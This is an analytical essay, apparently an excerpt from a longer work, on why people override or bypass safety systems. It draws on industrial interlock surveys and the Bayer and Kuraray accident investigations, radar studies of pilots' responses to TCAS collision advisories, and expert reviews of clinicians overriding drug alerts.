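On factory machines, an interlock usually protects the person using the machine. The standard for these interlocks, ISO 14119 (latest edition 2024), is mainly for designers and doesn't set out a permit procedure. Designers have to consider why someone might want to defeat the interlock and reduce that motive where they can, for example by providing a safe mode for setting up the machine. If a motive remains, they have to make the interlock harder to defeat.

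Much of the evidence on how often people defeat guards comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues asked about a thousand safety experts how common bypassing was and investigated about 200 machines in detail. They concluded that people had bypassed more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a report on a later survey by the insurers' research institute.

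For that survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022, the institute recruited 839 people, mostly safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. On average, they estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they worked for or supervised, with 17.2% defeated temporarily for particular tasks and 10% permanently. The estimates varied widely, and the respondents had chosen to take part.

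The earlier study's figure of a third is a share of safeguards in metalworking, and the later study's 27.2% is a share of machines across all industries, so the difference between them doesn't show a fall. For wood and metal companies alone, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Even so, 57.3% of the respondents believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over the previous decade, and only 18.5% thought it had become more common.

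The institute didn't ask how many of these bypasses anyone had authorised or logged, so the survey doesn't show what share went unrecorded. Permanent bypasses, though, seem inconsistent with a permit that expires.

Superiors often know about the bypasses. Of the respondents, 50.7% reported a case where a superior knew that someone had defeated a safeguard, and 16.9% gave a clear "no". DGUV treats the first group as working in companies where superiors tolerate the practice at least sometimes, and compares them with the second group.

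| Respondents' reports | Superiors tolerate it | Superiors don't |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The comparison doesn't establish the institute's conclusion that managers have a huge influence, though they may. Superiors have more chances to notice when workers defeat more safeguards, so the bypassing could partly explain why superiors know about it. Company size may also explain some of the gap. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines were affected, compared with 23.1% at large companies, and were more likely to report that a superior knew.

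### The task and the device

When asked which tasks most often led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. All of these jobs can require a worker to watch the machine move and control it precisely. If the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe way to do this, the worker has a strong incentive to defeat the safeguard.

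The type of safeguard also matters. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work. In addition, 21.3% had known a manufacturer's own staff to defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine, so operators' carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

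A form that asks each worker for a reason can hide a problem with the machine. If ten operators write "to clear a jam", a manager may see ten people taking a shortcut. Sorting the entries by machine might show that all ten used the same one, which jams every day and can't be cleared with its guard closed. Disciplining the operators would not stop the jams or remove the incentive to bypass the interlock.

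### Bayer CropScience, 2008

In August 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces the accident partly to an interlock bypass that some operators had come to treat as routine.

The vessel broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Because the reaction gives off heat, operators had to heat clean solvent in the vessel to 135°C before adding any waste. The methomyl would then break down as it arrived instead of building up. An interlock kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough.

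Operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. During startups, some of them bypassed the interlock, opened the valve by hand when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had worked before, but in August 2008 the crew had skipped the solvent and the heating, and equipment faults had made the waste far more concentrated than usual. With the interlock bypassed, they began feeding waste into the nearly empty vessel at about 4 a.m., and it exploded at 10:33 that night.

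Under Bayer's rules, changing a safety interlock required engineering approval and a password that the operators didn't have. But supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that caused trouble during startup. The CSB found that management didn't know operators were bypassing critical interlocks.

Management had received warnings. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators recommended revising the procedure for bypassing interlocks during startup. In 2005, a team reviewing the unit's hazards noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control system, but it recommended nothing to prevent this and assumed in its analysis that the interlocks would be working.

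Nobody entered the skipped solvent and heating steps in the shift log, and the night crew didn't tell the day crew that it had started filling the vessel. A day-shift operator believed the vessel was still empty, so didn't take the routine sample.

An honest request for a bypass could have prevented the accident in two ways. First, engineers could have checked a reason such as "The heater stops at 130°C" and learned that the heater needed fixing, a problem the 2005 team was apparently unaware of. Second, the same reason would not have justified a bypass on the day of the explosion, because anyone who checked the vessel would have found no hot solvent inside.

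### Kuraray, 2018

In May 2018, ethylene gas escaped and caught fire at Kuraray America's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, injuring 23 workers. The plant was restarting a reactor after maintenance. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) identifies the main cause as an emergency outlet that released the gas sideways, towards people. A disabled interlock was one of several reasons the pressure rose high enough to open that outlet.

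Earlier in the startup, liquid had not drained from the reactor because a manual valve was closed. While looking for the problem, operators disabled an interlock that would have cooled the reactor automatically if the pressure became too high. They never restored it, and the startup continued. The operators who disabled the interlock knew what they had done, but Kuraray had no effective system for making sure interlocks were working before a startup continued.

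Kuraray had a written bypass procedure, and the federal workplace safety regulator cited the company for not using it. The operators may have had a good reason to bypass the interlock while they were looking for the fault, but that reason no longer applied once they had found the closed valve. Approval alone would not have removed the danger, which came from leaving the interlock off afterwards. The time limit and the restoration check are meant to prevent that.

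Another form at the plant may have made the accident more likely. Operators could lower the pressure by opening an emergency valve that sent gas to a flare to be burned. To use it, they had to fill out a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove a plastic lock from the switch. Neither operator asked for permission to open the valve in the 87 minutes between the second high-pressure alarm, at 9:01 a.m., and the gas escape, at 10:28.

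The form was one of several obstacles. The operators had no training or instructions on when to use the valve, and they were trying to stay within an environmental limit on flaring. They had also forgotten that this reactor's emergency outlet opened at a much lower pressure than those on the plant's other three reactors. Still, the CSB concluded that the restrictions on using the valve contributed to the accident and recommended removing them. Operators had disabled another safeguard without a form or an approval, although they needed both to use this one.

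### How a strict permit can empty the log

A permit system records only the people who apply. Suppose a worker would gain 10 from a bypass, in time and trouble saved, and would lose 30 if caught doing it without a permit. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected loss from hiding the bypass is 3. The table shows what a worker who considers only these gains and losses would do, assuming that managers grant every request.

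| Cost of getting a permit | Chance of getting caught | Expected cost of hiding | What the worker does | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3 | Applies for a permit | An entry with a reason |
| 12 | 10% | 3 | Bypasses in secret | Nothing |
| 12 | 90% | 27 | Leaves the safeguard on | Nothing |
| 2 | 90% | 27 | Applies for a permit | An entry with a reason |

If a manager lengthens the form and requires more signatures, the worker moves from the first row to the second. The log empties, and the manager may conclude that people have stopped bypassing the safeguard, because the log is also empty in the third row. If superiors tolerate bypassing, the loss from getting caught might be only 5. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss from hiding the bypass is then 0.5, and the worker won't file even the quick permit.

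Researchers don't appear to have tested this directly by tightening a permit system and counting the bypasses independently. The Bayer case fits the pattern, since supervisors left the system unlocked instead of approving each bypass. But accident investigations cover plants where something went wrong, so they can't show how often strict permits work as intended.

### Would automatic detection solve this?

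A control system can log every bypass made through it, even if workers don't fill out a form. When DGUV asked what helps most to prevent people from defeating safeguards, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", which include control systems that detect a defeated safeguard. This was the most popular answer, but the survey only asked for opinions and didn't test any such system.

In the table, better detection moves the worker from the second row to the third, which is safer as long as the worker can still do the job. If the machine jams every day and nobody can clear it with the guard closed, the worker will be under pressure to find a bypass that the detector misses or a supervisor who will ignore the alert. Combining detection with a quick permit, as in the fourth row, gives people a reason to apply for one. Managers can then compare the permits with the detected bypasses to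 see how many bypasses went unreported.

Someone also has to act on what the system detects. Bayer's new control system showed the colour-coded status of every safety interlock on the operators' console, but nobody restored the bypassed interlock in the more than 18 hours between the start of feeding and the explosion. Some of the crew considered the bypass normal, so an alert to an engineer outside the crew might have had more effect. An automatic log could also have attributed the bypass to the wrong person, because operators were using a supervisor's login.

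At Kuraray, the control system produced 552 alarms in the three and a half hours before the gas escaped, or about 80 an hour for each of the two operators. They could easily have missed an additional message that an interlock was off.

Even a perfect detector might record that a machine ran for twelve minutes with its guard defeated, but not that the operator was freeing a jammed part and had no other way to watch it move. Someone has to ask for the reason, and an operator who expects punishment has good reason to say as little as possible. Nearly half of the German respondents (48.8%) wanted tougher action against defeating, which would make hiding a bypass riskier but might also make operators' explanations less honest.

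DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes a different approach that the 2006 study's researchers tried. When inspectors found a defeated safeguard, or someone at the company pointed one out, they asked the operator open questions about what the bypass made easier. They used the answers to look for changes to the machine that would make the bypass unnecessary.

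## Reasons given afterwards: pilots who depart from instructions and warnings

Aviation rules let pilots act first and explain later, because a captain who is about to hit another aircraft can't wait for permission to turn or climb. A plant can make technicians apply for a permit before they bypass an interlock, since the repair can usually wait.

In the United States, federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over how to fly it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asks for a written report, the pilot must send one.

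Under the other section, 14 CFR 91.123, pilots must keep to their air traffic control clearance, such as an assigned altitude, unless they obtain a new one, face an emergency or are responding to a resolution advisory. Pilots who depart from a clearance because of an emergency or an advisory must tell the controller as soon as possible. Controllers who give a flight priority in an emergency can ask the pilot for a detailed report, due within 48 hours, even if the pilot broke no rule.

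Under this section, only pilots who leave their clearance must tell the controller, so a pilot who ignores an advisory and carries on as cleared doesn't have to report anything. Hospital prompts, by contrast, ask for reasons only for overrides. Airlines can use their own rules to require reports of ignored advisories. In their guidance *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL (Europe's air traffic management organisation) expect crews to report every resolution advisory to their airline, whether or not they followed it.

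### How TCAS produces an advisory

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, tracks nearby aircraft through replies from their transponders, the radio units that report altitude. If it predicts a possible conflict, it first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that helps the crew look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed, but never to turn.

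If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice.

An advisory usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and sometimes later. International standards allow the pilot five seconds to start responding to the first advisory and two and a half seconds for any later one. Filling in a reason box for ten seconds would take twice the time allowed for the first response, and the pilot would be looking at a menu instead of the instruments.

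Pilots must follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, though warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it. They may not decline an advisory because a controller has told them to do the opposite or because they can see the other aircraft.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes an incident in which a small business jet was climbing as TCAS advised when a controller, trying to resolve the same conflict, told the crew to descend. They obeyed. The other aircraft, an Airbus A319, was already descending as its own TCAS advised, and the two passed 50 feet apart vertically and about a kilometre apart horizontally. The jet's crew had twice read back the controller's instructions without mentioning the TCAS advisory. Controllers are not supposed to redirect an aircraft that is responding to TCAS, but to follow that rule they need to know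 that it is responding.

In another incident, a regional jet on approach to land received an advisory to climb because of an ultralight aircraft. The pilot had seen the ultralight, judged that it was higher than the jet, and descended to pass beneath it. The ultralight was in fact 200 feet below the jet. The two aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically.

A pilot who declines an advisory also puts the other crew at greater risk, because the advice from their TCAS may depend on both aircraft complying. Like a doctor overriding a drug alert, the pilot may have information that the software lacks, but can rarely know what the other crew is about to do.

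Pilots sometimes have reason to think an advisory is unnecessary. TCAS takes no account of clearances, so it may predict a collision between two aircraft that are about to level off 1,000 feet apart, as cleared. It then gives one or both crews a level-off advisory, the most common type in busy European airspace. Like many of the alerts in Seoul, these advisories come from a system that lacks relevant context. But alert fatigue is less likely to explain why pilots ignore them, because advisories are rare. Among pilots in EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey who had received any in the past five years, 57.5% had received only one.

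### What the radar recorded

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured how pilots respond to TCAS advisories, using 12 months of radar recordings from core European airspace that covered more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit a message to the ground when TCAS gives an advisory, so the researchers didn't have to rely on crew reports. They found 1,503 advisories, about one for every 6,000 flight hours.

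They then examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They couldn't assess 144 of these because the messages didn't include the vertical speed limits TCAS had set. Using their first method, they found that pilots had followed 38% of the remaining 1,032.

This method compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed that TCAS required. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS advises the crew to level off. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then slows the climb at the expected rate, about 483 feet per minute each second. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The pilot has done what the standard expects, but this method doesn't count the advisory as followed. It may even class the response as "opposite", because the aircraft is still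 going up.

The second method works out what vertical speed the pilot could have reached by then, and adds a margin of 300 feet per minute for errors in the radar data. In this example, any climb slower than about 950 feet per minute counts as "following". A response is "opposite" only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

The table shows the results of both methods for the same 1,029 advisories to climb, descend or level off. It leaves out three advisories to maintain vertical speed.

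| Response after eight seconds | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%) | 318 (31%) |
| No response | No separate category | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

Under the first method, 315 of the 348 opposite responses were to level-off advisories, but under the second, only one response to a level-off advisory was opposite. Most of the pilots who appeared to defy TCAS were therefore late or still slowing down.

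The first edition of EUROCONTROL's study, in 2020, used only the first method. FlightGlobal reported the study's finding that pilots had responded to 33% of advisories in the opposite direction, and the international associations of pilots and air traffic controllers called the trend "alarming". Michalski and Drozdowski now think the first method may count too many responses as opposite, and say that recordings from the aircraft are needed to settle the question.

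Compliance was still poor after allowing for reaction time. When the researchers checked again at 12 seconds, pilots had followed 55% of continuing advisories according to the first method and 54% according to the second.

### Slow, weak or unwilling?

Under the second method, 10% of the advisories fall into the "no response" or "opposite" categories. Deliberate refusals are most likely to be in these categories, but so are cases where the pilot didn't notice the advisory, misunderstood it or was slow to react.

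Pilots' actions over the next four seconds help to show whether they were slow to comply or unwilling. Of the 63 advisories to climb or descend that had produced no response after eight seconds, 22 ended before the 12-second check. In the other 41 cases, only one pilot had started to comply by then, and only weakly. Four were moving further in the wrong direction, and 36 had still made no clear change. If most of these pilots had just been slow, more of them should have started to respond.

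Level-off advisories show a different pattern. Michalski and Drozdowski tracked 14 with no response after eight seconds, and in 11 the pilot had started to comply by 12 seconds.

Even so, a late or weak response can be deliberate. The researchers mention a common view that pilots often delay responding to a level-off advisory until they reach their assigned altitude. A pilot who does this overrides the advisory for a few seconds, but on radar looks much like one who was slow to react.

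The radar data are also imprecise. The recordings update about every four seconds, and tracking software smooths the aircraft's path to make it easier for controllers to read. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier article about the study, notes that a response measured at eight seconds after an advisory may have come as much as 11 seconds after it.

Crews can also prevent resolution advisories by setting TCAS to give only traffic advisories. They may do this after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 (0.6%) that reported this setting for at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet. They think most of these crews had selected it by mistake. The effect resembles an interlock bypass, and a count of ignored resolution advisories would miss these flights because TCAS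 does not issue them in this setting.

### What pilots said

EUROCONTROL asked pilots for their reasons in an anonymous online survey in 2017. Of the 3,800 who took part, 1,387 had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. Of these, 1,321 answered the next questions, and 194 said they had been involved in at least one case where the crew could not follow the advisory or did not follow it precisely.

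EUROCONTROL counted survey answers of "three or more" advisories as three, which gave a total of at least 2,048. Only 139 of the 194 pilots said how many advisories they had not followed, so EUROCONTROL assumed that the other 55 would have answered in the same proportions. It estimated that pilots had not followed 229 advisories, or 11% of the 2,048.

Pilots gave a reason in 131 cases.

| Reason for not following the advisory | Answers | Share |
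|---|---|---|
| Saw or visually avoided the other aircraft | 59 | 45% |
| Advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 20 | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 14 | 11% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 6 | 5% |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 | 5% |
| Contrary instruction from a controller | 5 | 4% |
| Heard that the other pilot was reacting | 4 | 3% |
| Late or incorrect response by the pilot flying | 3 | 2% |
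| Other reasons | 14 | 11% |

EUROCONTROL concluded that about 38% of the cases might be legitimate. That figure is generous because it includes the six pilots who did not trust TCAS. The international rules make no exception for distrust, although some of these pilots may have been right that the advisory was false.

The table gives only one reason for each case, but pilots can have several. In one of EUROCONTROL's example incidents, a regional jet had broken off its landing while an Airbus A320 was taking off below it. TCAS advised the jet to descend. The pilot declined because the jet was close to the ground and the A320 was in sight. Only the first reason is a valid exception, so a pilot who has to choose one has a good motive to say the jet was close to the ground.

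### Why one source found 11% and the other 45%

Under the second method, pilots departed from 45% of advisories, about four times the survey's estimate. The survey also asked what pilots did instead of following the advisory, and 139 answered. If their answers are typical of all the cases in the 11%, the two sources compare like this:

| Departure, as a share of all advisories | Survey | Radar, second method |
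|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | 5% | 9% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Excessive | 1% | 4% |
| Opposite | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 11% | 45% |

Weak responses account for about 27 of the 34 percentage points between the two totals. The survey asked about advisories that crews had not "precisely followed", so its wording covered weak responses, but pilots had to judge what counted as precise. A pilot who climbed too gently may sincerely remember complying. The radar study used a fixed standard, though errors in the data may have made some adequate responses look weak.

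Forgetting and reluctance probably also lowered the survey's figure, since pilots were recalling brief events from up to five years earlier and admitting to something their airline's rules usually forbid. Some were describing a colleague's decision. The respondent had not been flying the aircraft in 43% of the reports of advisories not followed, compared with 36% of the reports of advisories followed. EUROCONTROL suggests that junior officers may have been willing to report what others on the flight deck did.

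Other differences between the two sources explain less of the gap. The survey included very short advisories, which the radar study left out. Since these are hard to follow, removing them would probably lower the survey's figure and widen the gap. The survey may also have reached mainly airline pilots, who complied more often than business pilots in the radar study. But even airline pilots followed only 59% of advisories by the second method.

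Earlier estimates that EUROCONTROL collected also tend to be lower when they depend more on people recognising and reporting what they did. IATA searched incident databases for key words and found that pilots had not followed about 4% of advisories worldwide, and 1% in Europe. These searches could find a case only if someone had written about it using those key words. In 2011 data on flights in en-route airspace, pilots did not follow 35% of advisories, including 11% to which they did not react and 3% to which they reacted in the opposite direction.

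This also makes it risky to use the survey's reasons to explain the radar cases. In the survey, 46% of the advisories not followed came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13.5% of those followed. That fits with visual contact being the main reason for not following them, since pilots near an airport are more likely to see other aircraft. But the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude. By the first method, pilots followed only 4 of 28 climb advisories above about 29,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski point out that this contradicts the belief that the problem is mainly at low altitude. Pilots may well have seen the other aircraft in many of the cases they remember, but that doesn't explain weak responses they didn't know they had made.

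### Putting the reason beside the recording

An airline can do what neither study did and ask the crew about a response it has already measured. Aircraft record how they are flown, and airlines with a flight data monitoring programme download these recordings and search them for unusual events. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that they examine every resolution advisory, in roughly these steps:

1. **Measure the response.** An analyst checks whether the pilot reacted in time and reached the required vertical speed.
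2. **Look for a report.** The analyst checks whether the crew filed a safety report about the advisory.
3. **Contact the crew.** If they filed a report, the safety manager can speak to them directly. If they didn't, usually only a "gatekeeper", a person authorised to know who was flying, can contact them. The gatekeeper asks them to file one.
4. **Discuss the flight.** The safety manager goes through an animation of the recorded flight with both pilots, ideally with a training captain there too. If the crew never filed a report and their names remain protected, the gatekeeper holds the discussion instead.
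5. **Correct the problem.** The airline may offer more training, or change its procedures if the same problem keeps appearing.

The recording reveals the event, so a crew can't hide it by saying nothing, whereas a worker who bypasses an interlock without a permit sometimes can. The airline also learns about weak responses that the pilots believed were correct.

The recording can confirm some reasons, because it can show how long an advisory lasted, how close the aircraft was to the ground and whether the pilot began to respond. It can't confirm what the pilot saw through the window, which was the most common reason in the survey. But pilots had little to gain by inventing that reason, because it isn't a valid excuse.

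Hindsight can distort the pilots' account, especially once they have watched the animation, so an airline could ask for their account before showing them the recording.

Drozdowski and Michalski note that airlines regularly assess their crews' compliance but typically don't share the results, and that figures from a single airline wouldn't describe the whole system.

### How far the protection goes

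Pilots are more likely to give an honest reason if it won't be used to punish them. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise airlines to treat the discussion with the pilot as a chance to learn, but an airline's policies determine how well a gatekeeper protects the pilot's identity. A pilot may also see compulsory extra training as punishment, even if the airline doesn't.

The law adds some protection, with exceptions. In the United States, 14 CFR 13.401 bars the FAA from using data from an approved monitoring programme to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. 14 CFR 91.25 bars the FAA from using pilots' confidential incident reports to NASA in enforcement, except for accidents or criminal offences. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, its policy is to waive the penalty for people who reported promptly to NASA, but only if the violation was inadvertent.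 European Union Regulation 376/2014 also protects people who report safety events, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

These exceptions have a good purpose, since few people would want to protect a pilot who deliberately endangered passengers. But they make honesty riskier for a pilot who overrode an advisory after thinking about it. A pilot who says "I saw the other aircraft and decided not to climb" is describing a deliberate choice rather than a mistake, even if they sincerely believed it was safer. Whether that choice would lose the legal protection depends on the case, so a pilot who isn't sure has a reason to say "I was slow to react" instead.

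In the anonymous survey, 3 of the 131 answers blamed a late or incorrect response by the pilot flying, while 59 cited visual contact. If late or incorrect responses outnumbered visual contact in an airline's named reports, the airline would have reason to suspect that pilots were choosing the explanation that was safer for them to give. It could check the recordings, because a slow pilot usually starts to respond eventually.

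### Letting the autopilot respond

On some aircraft, the autopilot can follow the advisory. On Airbus aircraft with this function, an engaged autopilot changes the vertical speed as soon as TCAS gives the advisory. If the autopilot is off, the cockpit display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. In 2017, EUROCONTROL reported that the function was available for every Airbus type except the A340. Of the measures in the study, EUROCONTROL thought this was the only one crews could use to limit the danger after failing to follow an advisory correctly.

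Michalski and Drozdowski didn't identify which aircraft had the automatic function or were using it, so their data don't show whether it works better than a pilot's own response. By the second method, the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of advisories, the newer Boeing 737s (the 800 and 900 models) 54%, and Embraer regional jets 72%. The researchers saw no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing.

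Automatic flying makes compliance the default, so a pilot who wants to refuse has to take over from the autopilot. Making compliance the default also helped Goodwin's forecasters. For pilots, it should reduce the number of slow and weak responses and make the deliberate overrides easier to find among those that remain.

A pilot who takes over from the autopilot may still be following TCAS's advice. IATA and EUROCONTROL tell pilots to disengage the autopilot if it fails to hold the vertical speed that TCAS requires. If the aircraft then follows the advisory, the pilot was probably correcting the autopilot. If it doesn't, the recording alone may not show whether the pilot chose to refuse or tried to comply and flew the manoeuvre badly, so someone still has to ask the pilot.

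Airbus has also developed an autopilot function that prevents some advisories. If TCAS gives a traffic advisory while the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude, the autopilot reduces the rate of climb or descent early, which makes TCAS less likely to classify a normal level-off as a collision course. ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS, is also designed to reduce unnecessary advisories. It selects its advice from a table calculated in advance using a statistical model of how aircraft move. Fewer unnecessary advisories would give pilots less reason to distrust the rest.

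## Was the person right to override?

A flight recording shows whether a pilot followed an advisory to climb, but finding out whether the pilot should have followed it takes a separate investigation. Finding out whether a doctor was right to override an alert does too. The override rate doesn't show this, because a doctor who weighs every alert can have the same rate as one who never reads them.

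Suppose two clinicians each get 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong. Clinician A overrides exactly the 900 wrong ones. Clinician B overrides 90% of the alerts at random, or 810 wrong ones and 90 right ones.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts overridden | 900 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Right alerts overridden | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
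| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 90% |
| Discrimination | 1 | 0 |

Discrimination here means how much more often a person overrides the machine when it is wrong than when it is right:

discrimination = P(override | machine wrong) − P(override | machine right)

A scores 1 − 0 = 1, and B scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Someone who overrode every correct alert and no incorrect ones would score −1.

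Because 90% of the alerts were wrong, anyone who overrode them at random would match B's 90% of appropriate overrides. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore little evidence of good judgment until we know what share of all the alerts were wrong.

Discrimination doesn't measure how many mistakes a clinician makes or how serious they are. A clinician who overrides every alert and one who accepts every alert both score 0, but with these alerts the first makes 100 mistakes and the second makes 900.

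### Why auditors need the accepted alerts too

Suppose an auditor reviews all 900 of B's overrides and correctly finds that 810 of the alerts were wrong and 90 were right. The auditor still can't calculate B's discrimination, because that also depends on the 100 alerts that B accepted. The table shows three possibilities.

| The 100 accepted alerts | Wrong alerts overridden | Right alerts overridden | Discrimination |
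|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 810 of 810 (100%) | 90 of 190 (47%) | 0.53 |
| 90 wrong, 10 right | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 0 |
| All wrong | 810 of 910 (89%) | 90 of 90 (100%) | −0.11 |

The same audit result fits a clinician with considerable skill, one with none, and one who does slightly worse than chance.

Park and colleagues reviewed accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, so we can calculate discrimination for their sample of emergency doctors in Seoul. The doctors overrode 340 of 354 wrong alerts (96%) and 15 of 28 right ones (54%), which gives a discrimination of 0.42, so they weren't overriding at random.

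The log alone would not have shown this, because it recorded overrides for 186 of the 354 wrong alerts (53%) and 14 of the 28 right ones (50%), a discrimination of only 0.03. The difference between 0.03 and 0.42 comes from orders that doctors deleted and then re-entered. The 0.42 is still a rough figure, because the team chose similar numbers of logged overrides and acceptances instead of sampling all alerts at random, and because with only 28 right alerts, two different decisions would change it by 0.07.

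### What expert reviewers find

Most reviewers look only at overrides. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

Much of the variation in how often reviewers judge overrides appropriate reflects the type of alert. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined appropriate. They judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for suggestions based on the patient's age and 2.2% for those based on kidney function. This is probably because nearly all the duplicate-drug alerts were useless and most of the kidney alerts were sound, rather than because clinicians were much better at judging duplicates than kidney function.

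Clinicians can be doing well even when few of their overrides are appropriate. Poly and colleagues list a study of intensive care units in which clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients and followed the rest. Reviewers judged 14.3% of those overrides appropriate. If almost all the alerts were right, most of the few overrides would be mistakes. But nobody reviewed the accepted alerts, so we don't know how many of them were right.

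A prescriber's override rate is also a poor guide to whether their overrides are appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied alerts about drugs and doses that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. They compared the 25 heaviest overriders, who overrode 95.0% of their alerts, with others who overrode 78.9%. Reviewers judged 28.4% of the first group's overrides appropriate and 31.6% of the second group's.

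Differences between groups of doctors may also come from the alerts they receive. In the sample that Slight and colleagues took from heavy overriders, 76% of overrides by female doctors were appropriate, compared with 56% of those by male doctors. The reviewers classed certain drug pairs as inappropriate, including sildenafil (Viagra) with a common prostate drug. Doctors who treat more men will see that alert more often, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their patients.

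### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 for judgments about overrides. In Seoul, kappa was only 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded well.

High agreement between reviewers comes partly from preparation. Cho and colleagues tested their criteria on 50 overrides and revised them until the reviewers agreed on more than 90%, then reached a kappa of 0.93 in the main review. This shows that two people could apply the same checklist consistently, but a different checklist might have given a very different answer.

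Poly and colleagues list two studies of interaction alerts that both cover 2009 to 2011 and have override rates of about 60%, so the studies probably drew on the same practices. In one, Slight and colleagues judged 68% of overrides appropriate, while the figure in the other was 12%. The studies sampled different overrides, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Slight and colleagues mostly judged whether the two drugs were dangerous together. They separately found that prescribers had carried out the desired action, such as ordering a test, in 214 of the 338 overrides they judged appropriate. If they had also required this action, the appropriate share would have fallen from 68% to 43%.

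The criteria for judging overrides can also determine the result in advance. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides in the Intensive Care* (2018) covers overrides that clinicians explained with the reason "Inaccurate warning". Reviewers judged none of the 15 interaction overrides appropriate, because they rejected any override that exposed the patient to the risk described in the alert, however rare the harm. A second team, working in what appear to be the same intensive care units during some of the same months, judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate.

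Hindsight is another problem. Both Cho and Slight had reviewers read the patient's record from the date of the alert onwards, so the reviewers could see what happened next. Showing them only the record as it stood when the doctor placed the order would avoid this.

### Harm after an override

If reviewers can tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, patients should be harmed more often after the inappropriate ones. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for this, and all five reported more harm after inappropriate overrides.

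One study covered 2,448 overrides of drug alerts in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital in 2016 and 2017. Pharmacists judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know those verdicts, looked for injuries the drug might have caused in patients who had received it. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and how ill the patients were.

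This is good evidence that the pharmacists could recognise dangerous prescriptions. But 52 of the 56 injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and the most common type was a change on a heart tracing that the researchers counted as an injury once it passed a set threshold. The reported rates also imply that most of the 56 injuries followed overrides the pharmacists had called appropriate, because there were far more of those.

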